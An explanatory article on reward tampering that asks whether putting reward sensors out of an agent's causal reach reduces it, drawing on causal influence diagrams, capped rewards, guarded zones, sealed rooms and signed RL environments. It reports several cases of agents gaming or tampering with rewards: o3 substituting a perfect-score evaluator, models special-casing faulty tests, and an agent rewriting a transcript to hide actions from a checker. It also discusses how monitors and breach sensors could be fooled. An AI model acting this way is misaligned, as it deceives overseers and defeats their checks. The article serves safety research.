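# Does placing reward sensors causally far from an agent's actuators reduce reward tampering?

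## Reward tampering, causal diagrams and what "causally far" can mean

Reward tampering is improper influence by an artificial agent on the process that produces its own reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brought higher rewards. The designer chooses a reward that should rise when the agent does its task well. But the reward comes from a device or program, and an agent that can act on that device or program can sometimes raise the reward without doing the task. One proposed remedy is to put the measuring equipment where the agent's actions can't easily affect it. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of distance between the equipment and the agent.

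### How an agent gets its reward

An agent acts through *actuators*, such as a motor, a shell command, a file edit or a message. *Sensors* measure the world to produce reward, and can be a camera, a counter, a test suite or a person's rating. A reward function, usually a computer program, then turns the readings into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats the whole chain as one object, the *reward process*, which consists of the sensors, data links, reward function, and any human feedback that trains or corrects the function.

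When current language models are trained, the causal chain can be very short. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the recent progress of reasoning models to training with a *verifier*, a program that checks each answer and returns the reward. When the agent's job is to write and run code, the verifier may be a file in the same folder the agent is editing. This is a large part of why causal distance has become a practical question.

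An agent's *observed reward* is the number it receives. Its *intended reward* is the number it would receive if the reward process measured the task correctly. Training acts only on the observed reward, so it does not by itself close a gap between the two. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured such a gap by turning the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based test environments, into text tasks for language models. Without any training on the tasks, the models collected high observed reward but did worse on a safety objective hidden from them. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward then widened the gap in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

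*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains an early statement of the problem. Textbook reinforcement learning treats reward as something that comes from the environment. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that something physical always has to compute the reward, even when it is as abstract as the score of a board game, and that an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. They also described an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes. They thought interference with the physical reward machinery was especially hard to avoid, and more worrying when a human supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person. Their suggested remedies included a sandbox that isolates the agent from its reward signal and training methods that keep the agent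 from understanding how its reward is produced. They presented both as preliminary and noted that work on the problem had so far been mostly theoretical.

### Tampering and gaming

"Reward hacking" usually means getting high reward without doing the intended work. The term covers several behaviors, and moving a sensor affects them differently.

*Reward function tampering* changes the program or the feedback that computes the reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a real case. METR tests AI models on software and AI research tasks, and on one programming task OpenAI's model o3 put a stand-in where the evaluator should have been. The stand-in returned a perfect score whatever the submitted program did. (Strictly, o3 received no reward in these tests, only a score. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had taught the model.)

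*Sensor tampering* leaves the reward function alone and changes how the sensor's reading relates to the task. Everitt and colleagues call this "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function, and count it as tampering only if the agent pushes that relationship outside the range the designer intended. A robot with a camera on its head changes what the camera sees whenever it turns, but that is within the intended range. Their hypothetical example of tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. METR saw something close to this in practice when o3 disabled a step that the scoring code needed to time a program properly, so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

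*Gaming* means earning reward that the designer did not intend while the reward process stays intact. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an example from inductive reasoning, where a model sees labelled examples and should infer the general rule. Models trained with a verifier often list the label of each example instead. This is gaming because the verifier runs as written but wrongly accepts these lists.

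Everitt and colleagues count sensor tampering as a form of gaming, because the reward function is intact but receives a false reading. For a question about sensor placement, it is better to separate sensor tampering from other gaming. Moving a sensor may stop an agent from altering it, but would not stop a model from listing labels, which doesn't involve touching the sensor. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses terms even more loosely, applying "reward and measurement tampering" to any optimisation that exploits the feedback channel and produces illusory gains.

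### Causal influence diagrams

Much of the theory uses causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the reward. Squares stand for decisions. Diamonds stand for utility, the quantity the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. Circles, called chance nodes, stand for all other variables. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

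*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the notation with a fitness app. The app recommends a calorie intake (a square) to improve the user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how active the user is (a circle), but the app cannot measure activity. It has only a step count from a tracker (another circle), so a dotted arrow runs to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity.

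A diagram of this kind has no numbers. To turn it into a full model, one specifies, for each circle and diamond, the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. The agent supplies a policy π(A | Pa_A), which gives the probability of each action A given the information Pa_A that the dotted arrows bring in. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total utility. Even without these probabilities, the graph shows that X cannot influence Y if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y. A chain shows only that influence is possible, since with some probabilities changing X has no effect on Y.

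### The parcel robot

Take a warehouse robot that sorts parcels. A counter above the right shelf adds one to its reading whenever a parcel arrives there, and a program pays the robot one point for each unit on the reading. The diagram has a square for the robot's action, circles for the parcels on the right shelf, the state of the counter and the reading, and a diamond for the reward. "State of the counter" takes in its alignment, its cleanliness and whatever happens to be in front of it. Two routes lead from action to reward:

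- intended path: □ action → ○ parcels → ○ reading → ◇ reward
- tampering path: □ action → ○ state of the counter → ○ reading → ◇ reward

The *intended path* runs through the task, and a *tampering path* is any path that bypasses it. The diagrams in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) make a similar distinction, with a green arrow for the influence the designer wants and red arrows for the rest.

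Let P be the number of parcels, C the state of the counter and F the reward program. The reading is O = O(P; C) and the observed reward is R = R(O; F). If the robot has shelved 12 parcels and the counter is in order, O = 12 and R = 12. If the robot then disturbs the counter so that it registers 40 arrivals, the observed reward is 40 but the intended reward is still 12. A robot that could reach F over the network would have another tampering path, action → reward program → reward, which does not pass through the reading.

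A robot that takes one parcel off the shelf and puts it back forty times also earns 40 points. This is gaming, because the counter works and the program is unchanged. The robot affects its reward only through the intended causal path, so no protection for the counter would prevent it.

Not every influence on the counter is tampering. A robot that wipes dust off the lens changes the state of the counter and makes the reading more accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward function tampering is undefined if we describe only states, actions and rewards. To define it, someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions it should track the task.

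No designer can reward the robot for parcels directly, without relying on the reading. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show this limit in a diagram with the same shapes. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather, whose trainers have records of temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine. The trainers cannot reward a correct answer about sunshine as such, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility. The warehouse robot's reward likewise depends on the reading, so anything that changes the reading changes the reward. Majha and colleagues compare diagrams where reward depends on the agent's observations with diagrams where it comes directly from the state of the world, and their agent gains from corrupting its observations only in the first kind.

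A useful reward needs the intended path, because if the robot's sorting didn't affect the sensor's reading, the reward would carry no information about sorting and couldn't teach it. So a designer can't cut the robot off from its sensor completely, and has to close the tampering path while leaving the intended one open. That looks feasible with a counter and a shelf, but it is much harder when the sensor is a person. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, considers a recommender system that earns reward when users "like" a post. People read a post before they like it, and reading it can also change their mood or preferences, so both paths go through the same act of reading.

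For software agents, the equivalent of the shelf is the *handoff*, in which the agent's output passes to a separated verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) copies only the expected output files into a fresh sandbox for checking, but warns that tampered files can still mislead the isolated verifier. A common measure of such defences is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an agent told to cheat gets full reward without doing the task.

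### Four meanings of "far"

In the most literal sense, a sensor is causally farther from an actuator when the path between them has more arrows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues define the length of a path as the number of its edges, which gives the tampering path above a length of three. If the warehouse sends the reading through a log server on another floor, the length becomes four. The extra step does not reduce tampering by itself, because a server that relays readings unchanged will relay false ones too. Length also depends on how detailed the diagram is. Splitting the arrow from counter to reading into lens, photocell and voltage would make the path longer without any change to the hardware. Every added link is also one more thing to interfere with. If the robot can get at the log server, the diagram gains a new path that avoids the counter.

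"Far" can also mean that influence along the path is weak or hard to exert. Suppose a robot earns 30 points for an hour of honest sorting. It could instead spend the first 20 minutes trying to disturb a counter on a high bracket. If it succeeds, with probability p, the counter reads 1,000 points. If it fails, it sorts for the remaining 40 minutes and earns 20. The attempt yields 1,000p + 20(1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 30 once p passes about 1%. A high bracket may well push p below that threshold, in which case the robot would score more on average by sorting honestly. A more dexterous robot would need a higher bracket or a cap on the reading. The causal diagram is the same in all these cases. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that results read off the graph do not help compare the strength of different incentives, so claims about this kind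 of distance need measurements.

A stricter meaning is that the agent has no *write access*, the ability to change a part of the reward process. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the action to the state of the counter. A locked cage around the counter would do this if the lock held. Removing the arrow matters because an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence a variable in order to raise reward, can exist only for variables on a path from decision to reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately does the opposite, giving a language model write access to the environment that evaluates its code, and the model replaces the test function with one that passes everything. The paper uses this setup to test a method that works on the model's internal representations, but acknowledges that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler.

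In the remaining sense of "causally far", the agent has no *read access*, so it cannot see how a part of the reward process works. This removes a dotted arrow from the diagram but leaves every solid one. A robot that knows nothing about the counter can still bump into it, and if the bump raises the reading, training will reinforce bumping. Ignorance makes a deliberate attack less likely but not impossible. There is some evidence that read access matters. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench suite of tasks as on the HCAST suite, and offers as a possible reason that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks. But those tasks also ran with different supporting software and may have been harder, so the figure does not isolate the effect of read access.

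An agent can have read access to its evaluation without having write access. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), one language model improves the harness of another, meaning the prompts, tools and code around it. The improving model may read the expected answers and validation scores because it needs them to diagnose failures. It can write only to the harness and its own workbench, and the scoring code stays on a host system outside its sandbox. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) varies the two kinds of access separately for agents that build machine-learning models. One regime leaves everything open. Another computes the score from a clean copy of the evaluation code kept outside the agent's workspace, so edits to the local copy don't affect the score, but training code can still read the test data. A third blocks the test data but leaves the evaluation code editable, and the fourth applies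 both protections. Training on the test answers doesn't alter the scoring, so it counts as gaming rather than tampering, and even a perfectly protected evaluator would not stop it.

*Separation* means placing part of the reward process where the agent lacks write access, read access or both. Whether moving a sensor away reduces tampering depends on what the move changes. A longer cable adds an arrow to the causal diagram but may have no effect on tampering. A high bracket makes tampering less likely for a particular robot. A cage removes a causal path from the agent to the sensor for as long as the cage holds. Secrecy leaves that path in place, so the agent could still interfere with the sensor by accident.

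Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this picture. The first is that designers should put the measurement out of the agent's reach with sandboxes and permissions, as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 and as designers of language-model training environments now do. The second is that distance alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent which learns its goal from observation can never distinguish the reward message from what the message represents. It may conclude that the goal is for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute that. The third conclusion is that designers should change what the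 agent optimises. For instance, an agent could judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan to rewrite the function would earn nothing extra. The three conclusions are compatible up to a point, since an engineer can isolate the measurement today and still doubt that the isolation will hold against a much more capable agent.

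## The case for putting measurements out of the agent's reach

An agent that can earn reward either by doing its task or by interfering with the reward process tends towards whichever brings more reward for less effort. On this view, separation can be useful even if tampering remains possible, provided that tampering becomes difficult or unreliable enough that the agent does better by doing its task.

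Suppose honest work is worth H after subtracting the effort. An attempt to tamper takes effort worth k, succeeds with probability p, and brings G if it succeeds and L if it fails. The attempt is worth pG + (1 − p)L − k on average, and beats honest work only if this exceeds H. A designer can influence every term. A locked enclosure around the sensor lowers p, and a longer path to the sensor raises k. A cap on the reading lowers G, and a penalty for getting caught lowers L. Better tools for the task raise H.

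### Honest work, cheating and hopeless tasks

Training can have the same effect even if the agent doesn't work this out for itself. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models reinforcement learning as selection among behaviours, where a behaviour becomes more frequent whenever its net reward is above average. Honest work on a solvable task nets 1 − e. On an unsolvable task, an honest agent gives up and nets 0. Cheating nets 1 − k, and hiding it from a monitor subtracts a further c. A developer can withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, or can make sure that cheating earns nothing whether or not the monitor detects it, for example by fixing the weakness that made cheating possible.

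To see the difference, let e = 0.2 and k = c = 0.05, and let the monitor catch 90% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating. The payoffs are then:

| Behaviour | Cheating always rewarded | Reward withheld if detected | No reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
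| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Withholding the reward when cheating is detected restores honest work on tasks the agent knows it can solve, but hidden cheating is still its best option on tasks it can't. Removing the reward for cheating altogether makes cheating a loss on every task. A sensor the agent cannot alter likewise makes tampering a loss, without relying on a monitor to detect it.

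If separation is imperfect, so that tampering with the sensor succeeds with probability p and failure earns nothing, an attempt has an expected net reward of p − k. With the numbers above, honest work on a solvable task is the better option as long as p is below 85%, so even a mediocre barrier would be enough. On a hopeless task, where the alternative is zero, p has to be below 5%. A barrier that makes tampering more laborious helps here. If it raises k to 0.30, the agent gives up at any p below 30%. Hochberg notes that nobody has tested how well such payoff conditions apply to the training of language models.

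Two studies of language models found more reward hacking as tasks got harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games and a mock file system with planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, made honest solutions harder by adding steps, enlarging the data and tightening budgets, but left the exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose in all models. Even models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated measurably on the hard ones, so a barrier that looks sufficient on easy tasks may not be sufficient on harder ones.

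Reading a solution file is gaming rather than tampering, so the results from the games support the general claim that the relative difficulty of cheating matters, but they don't measure the effect of moving a sensor. When Roth and colleagues let three models play ten consecutive games of Wordle with full memory of earlier ones, the models often needed several games to find the hack, and after using it once they almost always used it again. If training works in a similar way, putting measurements out of reach may have a second benefit, because an agent that never discovers a shortcut can't make a habit of using it.

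### A distant sensor, a cap and guarded zones

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applies this reasoning to a hypothetical agent that plans with a learned model of the world and earns reward for making paperclips. The designer puts a counter where the paperclips are made, some distance from the computer that runs the agent. At each time step, the counter sends its count to the computer's input registers, which the reward function reads.

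The agent therefore optimises the number in the registers. It can raise that number by making more paperclips, by altering the counter to send higher counts, or by altering the computer to put higher counts in the registers directly. Holtman considers an attack on the computer the most worrying, because it might also damage safety software running there.

The distance achieves very little at this stage. A false reading could be as large as 10^10000. A plan with a 1% chance of producing that number has a far higher expected reward than any amount of honest production, and no ordinary obstacle lowers the 1% by enough to matter. Holtman therefore caps the reward per time step at a constant M:

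R = min(M, count)

M is a high estimate of what the agent could produce even after drastically improving its methods, and Holtman's example is M = 5,000. A planning agent usually discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1. The most the agent can ever expect from tampering is then

B = M + γM + γ²M + … = M / (1 − γ)

Holtman leaves γ open. With γ = 0.99, B is 5,000 / 0.01 = 500,000.

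The cap limits what the agent can gain by tampering but doesn't change how many paperclips it gives up to do so. Holtman says that in some cases this alone will suppress tampering. Such a case is easy to construct. An agent that honestly makes 4,000 paperclips per step expects 400,000 in discounted reward. Suppose it could tamper with certain success, but had to stop production for n steps to do it. It would then get 0.99^n × 500,000, which drops below 400,000 once n reaches 23. So if reaching and altering the counter takes at least 23 steps of lost production, honest work earns more reward. Physical distance matters here because a longer journey takes more steps, whereas without the cap, tampering would earn more however long the journey took.

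Amodei and colleagues suggested reward capping in 2016 and noted two limits. A cap cannot stop cheating that yields a reward of ordinary size, as when a cleaning robot shuts its eyes, and a designer may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward per step. In Holtman's design, discounting keeps the total bounded. The first limit still applies, because an agent that makes 2,000 paperclips per step can gain a lot by faking 5,000. Setting the cap M too low removes the reward for improving production beyond it, but setting it too high gives the agent more to gain by tampering. Holtman addresses this with an input terminal through which people can update M over the agent's lifetime.

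The next measure is a pair of guarded zones, one around the counter and one around the computer. Sensors of the kind found in burglar alarms send a breach signal of 1 while any object is inside a zone, and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

R = min(M, count) − β × B × breach

With any β above 1, the penalty for a single detected step inside a zone exceeds the most the agent could gain by tampering. But the agent may have a plan that will probably go undetected. Suppose the plan has a 99% chance of never triggering the sensors, and β = 200. Detection would bring a penalty of 200B, so the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, or 1,000,000. The gain is at most B, or 500,000, so the agent expects to lose at least 500,000. It still expects a loss if the breach happens later, because discounting shrinks the penalty and the gain by the same factor.

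If q is the chance of detection, the penalty deters tampering whenever q × β is greater than 1. At q = 1%, β must be above 100, so a β of 200 is twice the threshold. If the agent found a method with q = 0.1%, a β of 200 would give an expected penalty of only 0.2B, which might not be enough.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

The q in this calculation is the agent's own prediction, so the penalty deters the agent only if its world model correctly predicts the outcome of a breach. An agent that wrongly expects to get away with a breach will attempt it, and the alarm will go off too late to affect the decision.

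Holtman's earlier paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), illustrates this with a car factory. The agent considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and driving it into the building that houses the agent's computer. It has no record of how the sensors respond to a spotted robot, and its world model wrongly puts the chance of detection at 0.027% per step. With β = 200, the agent therefore expects a penalty of only 0.54B for ten steps inside the zone. It sends the robot in, the radar detects the robot at once, and the tampering corrupts the agent's software and blows up the factory. Holtman thinks such a chain of errors is not very likely, and that predicting whether radar will notice a robot looks easy compared with the predictions self-driving cars have to make. Designers could also measure the risk in simulation before deciding how large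 to make the zone.

The 2020 paper also describes a fuller physical layout, in which the computer stands in its own building some distance from the factory, connected to it by long, mostly underground cables. Breach sensors on the computer's surface monitor the five metres of mostly empty space around it, and they both alert human responders and feed the penalty. Encryption protects the data on the cables, but the agent still has an incentive to attack the equipment at either end. In this layout, distance helps mainly by making an approach slow and easy to see. The five metres are a safety margin, like making a bridge three times stronger than the calculations require, and engineers have to set it partly by judgement. Holtman accepts that no layout is absolutely secure against the most motivated attackers, and the objection that isolation won't scale to more capable agents starts from this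 limit.

In both papers, Holtman advises against using an astronomically large penalty to get around this uncertainty. An agent facing such a penalty would divert resources from production to defending the zone against earthquakes and human intruders, which is wasteful and could endanger people who meant no harm.

The 2021 paper's preferred safeguard is a decoy. A third guarded zone surrounds a button, and pressing the button earns a reward greater than B. The penalty for entering this zone is greater than the reward for the button but smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that discovers an easy way to fool breach sensors will do best by going for the button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. This relies on the agent having limited resources, so that it can't attack everything at once. It also relies on the agent planning with a world model that the designer has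 built without the shutdown, since otherwise the agent would have a reason to disable the shutdown before pressing the button.

None of these measures stops the agent from staging fake scenes in front of the counter, as Holtman already acknowledged in the 2020 paper. The agent can do this because it works at the place of production, and the counter has to respond to what happens there. The proposed remedy is for people to correct the reward function whenever they discover such a loophole.

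### A sealed room

Holtman's agent could reach the counter if it gave something up. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a more extreme design, which removes the route while the reward is at stake. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only.

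The set-up therefore separates the agent from the outside world in time as well as space, since nothing the agent does can affect that world until all its rewards for the episode are fixed. A causal influence diagram of this set-up contains no path from the agent's actions, through the outside world, to any reward the agent is trying to raise. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over anything outside. Seizing control of a power station, for example, would gain it nothing.

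Even so, the diagram describes the real causal structure, but the agent acts on what it has learned about that structure. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent could conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds later, and that it should therefore trick the operator into starting a process that alters the memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the memory, that interpretation fits past experience as well as the intended one. They propose favouring world models that need little memory to predict an episode, assuming that modelling outside events takes extra memory. Under that assumption, they prove that the agent will probably eventually settle on a model in which outside events don't affect its reward. The algorithm is far too demanding to run. The operator also stays in the room, where the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and being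 correct earns reward only to the extent that the operator can recognise it.

### A signed record for software agents

Many training environments for software agents compute the reward from what the agent leaves behind at the end of an episode, such as code on which the verifier runs tests. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Signed RL Environments* that an agent may fake a test run, report a check it never made, or break a rule along the way without leaving a trace in the final state. Reading the episode's transcript won't reliably catch this behavior if the agent can write to the transcript.

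A companion paper, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, demonstrates that last problem with a scripted agent. By rewriting a transcript within its reach once, the agent hid two of its actions from a simple keyword check that stood in for a judge. A record outside its reach still contained both. The demonstration shows only that such tampering is possible. In a pilot of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript.

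*Signed RL Environments* moves the evidence as well as the verifier out of the agent's reach. Building and running an environment involves four steps:

1. The designer restricts the agent to recorded ways of acting. The agent can run a command, write a file or end the episode, and a program called the harness carries out its commands. Requests to the network go to a proxy that answers them itself and forwards nothing. A packet filter drops all other traffic except to the task's own services, which run in separate containers (isolated environments on the same machine) and keep their own logs.
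2. A signer that the agent cannot reach adds a cryptographic signature to every command and network request before it takes effect. If some files are off limits, the signer also records every time the operating system reports that something has opened one. At the end it signs the final state of the services and of the agent's files. Anyone who edits this record later will break its signatures.
3. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record. It gives each requirement of the task a 0 or a 1, and the reward is 1 only if every requirement gets a 1. A record with a gap or a broken signature earns 0. Anyone with a copy of the record can recompute the reward.
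4. Before releasing a task, the designer puts its grader through a gate. Honest solutions have to score 1, and scripted cheats have to score 0.

The signer records every command as evidence but doesn't block any, and the verifier is meant to ensure that cheating earns no reward. The verifier checks what happened rather than how the agent phrased its commands, so an agent can't avoid detection by rewording a command that opens a forbidden file. This setup requires three extra containers per episode and an exchange with the signer for every action, which is a modest overhead for a training environment.

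The gate matters because a tamper-proof verifier may still reward the wrong behavior. The three released tasks include four honest solutions and 40 scripted cheats of eight kinds, including false reports, faked test evidence and secrets sent out in encoded form. Most of the cheats do the whole job honestly and add one violation, so a score of 0 shows that the grader caught that violation. During testing, one script disguised a secret and scored 1 until Ghosh changed the grader. Each hole found became a new cheat or test in the next version. Ghosh lists one remaining case in which narrow special-casing would still score 1, and warns that a model trained against these graders may find more.

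### The results and their limits

In the main experiment, three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, were told to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that contained other services' secrets. Each model attempted the task eight times. The agents opened the forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes (seven for Haiku, three for Sonnet and one for Opus), usually while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the leaked key, which opens every file. A verifier that checked only the final state would have missed these violations.

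Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the limit where the agent was likely to run the search, named the files the agent could search, and explained that filtering a search's output doesn't make the search allowed. The count fell to 0 of 24 (p = 0.0001), though of the three models, only Haiku showed a significant drop on its own. Full passes rose from 11 to 23 of 24.

This effect comes from the wording rather than the placement, since the signer, the verifier and the forbidden file were in the same places in both versions of the task. The experiment does show that separation can help with detection, because the signed record caught violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Detection is necessary for withholding reward, but the experiment doesn't show that agents cheat less as a result.

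*Truthgate* found a similar effect of wording. Sonnet 5.5 attempted 60 programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, and it cheated on 22 of them by writing code to fit the faulty test. Adding one sentence cut that to 8 when the sentence announced an AI reviewer, and to 6 when it announced a human reviewer or only said that the session was recorded. A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests, which didn't mention checking, produced the lowest count, 1. The cost-benefit argument doesn't predict this last result. Current models respond to instructions as well as to the prospect of getting caught, so payoffs alone don't fully explain their behavior.

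In 127 episodes on eight hardened tasks in *Signed RL Environments*, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the grader would have rewarded. This is the paper's most relevant result on separation, but Ghosh reports no comparison with unhardened versions of the tasks, so the number of shortcuts the hardening prevented is unknown. It may be small, because in *Truthgate*, where cheating did earn a pass, Opus 5.5 cheated in only 5 of 180 attempts at impossible tasks. At that rate, one would expect three or four cheats in 127 episodes. Only one of the eight tasks is public, which limits outside checking, though Ghosh's organisation, Cygnux Labs, shares the other tasks in its collection with non-commercial researchers on request. It also licenses them to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the graders being hard to cheat.

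Measuring the effect of separation itself requires running the same agents on the same tasks, first with the verifier within their reach and then with it out of reach. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* makes this comparison.

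## The case against relying on distance

Moving the sensor farther away may still leave a route from the agent's actions through the sensor to the reward. If it does, the agent may have a reason to use that route, and a more capable agent may succeed where today's agents fail. Testing a barrier therefore shows only whether it stops the agents tested. Distance can also take away the agent's reasons for keeping the sensor accurate and make the reward a poorer guide to the task.

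### When an incentive exists

Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive through a thought experiment. Take an agent that follows its best policy, and leave everything as it would be under that policy except for one variable, X. Give X the value it would have had if the agent had taken some other action d. If the expected utility changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

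E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

where U is the total utility, U_{X_d} is the utility when X alone responds to d, and pa_D is what the agent knows when it decides. If several policies are equally good, the condition has to hold for all of them.

Suppose the parcel robot can spend a shift either sorting 12 parcels or trying to disturb the counter. An attempt works one time in ten and makes the counter read 40 whatever is on the shelf. Sorting earns 12 points and an attempt earns 4 on average, so the best policy is to sort. Now suppose the 12 parcels still arrive, but the counter responds as if the robot had made an attempt. The expected reading is then 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8. Because this differs from 12, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the counter, even though its best policy is to leave the counter alone. If a cage makes the attempt impossible, the counter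 is in the same state whatever the robot does, so the expected reading stays at 12 and the incentive is gone.

Checking the definition directly requires numerical values, but Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so letting X respond to a different action changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X can't change the utility. Conversely, they show how to choose numbers that produce the incentive in any diagram with such a path. The restriction to one decision is less limiting than it sounds, because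 the decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It would benefit from choosing its users' initial opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because it can't influence them. The opinions users hold after reading its posts do lie on a causal path from its recommendations to clicks, so the system can have an incentive to shape them.

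### What the criterion implies about distance

The criterion doesn't depend on the length of the path, so relaying the readings through a log server does nothing to rule out an incentive. If the warehouse adds a database after the log server, the route becomes:

□ action → ○ state of the counter → ○ reading → ○ log entry → ○ database entry → ◇ reward

The diagram now admits incentives on four variables along this route instead of two. Some of these incentives are harmless, since the designer wants the robot to influence the database entry by sorting parcels. But the criterion doesn't distinguish influence through the task from influence by other means, so an engineer who adds a relay has to check separately for other ways the robot could affect it.

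Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because its arrows show only possible influence. A sensor may therefore be safe in practice even though the diagram alone can't establish this.

Even if a proof shows that an agent has no incentive to influence a variable, the agent may still change it, because the definition of incentive ignores side effects. A robot whose fastest route runs over a cable would damage the cable even if it had nothing to do with the robot's reward. The proof also depends on someone knowing the causal relationships well enough to draw the diagram, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. The diagram has no arrow between the robot and the caged counter because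 it assumes that the robot can't open the lock. If the robot learns to open it, the diagram becomes inaccurate, and the theorem, though still valid, no longer tells us about the robot's incentives in the warehouse.

### Why isolation may not scale

Everitt and colleagues object to isolation because deciding whether a real task is complete takes a complicated mechanism, and an agent might influence any part of it. They doubt that isolation and encryption will last because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

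Two of their examples involve routes that a designer could easily leave out of the diagram. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. This gives button presses a way to change the score other than through ordinary play. The bug is real, but the example of an agent using it to set its own score is hypothetical. In the other example, also hypothetical, a manufacturer updates an agent over a wireless link, and the agent works out how to write its own update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. Moving the manufacturer to another continent would make no difference, because the link exists to cover that distance.

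This is an expectation about future agents, and nobody has proved or measured it. Even if it's correct, a barrier could hold for many years, and defences might improve as fast as the agents do. Still, isolation fails if the agent can use even one causal path that the designer assumed was absent.

Michael Cohen proposed the sealed room with Vellambi and Hutter. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he says engineers could probably make the room secure enough that even an arbitrarily capable agent couldn't take over the world from inside it. A detector would end the episode early at any sign of a leak. But the room protects the outside world rather than the reward. The agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which Cohen considers bad but not disastrous because the damage would be limited to one person.

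### Sensors that the agent also needs

Moving a sensor away from an agent can remove a reason for the agent not to tamper with it. Suppose the parcel robot steers by the same camera that counts its parcels. Covering the lens with a photograph of a full shelf would raise the robot's reward but also blind it. If the counting camera is a separate device above the shelf, the robot can cover it and still see to steer.

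The argument draws on *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which studies idealised agents that can reprogram their own inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent. It is a function that takes the world's true output and gives the agent an observation. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action on the world. At first the box passes the world's output on unchanged.

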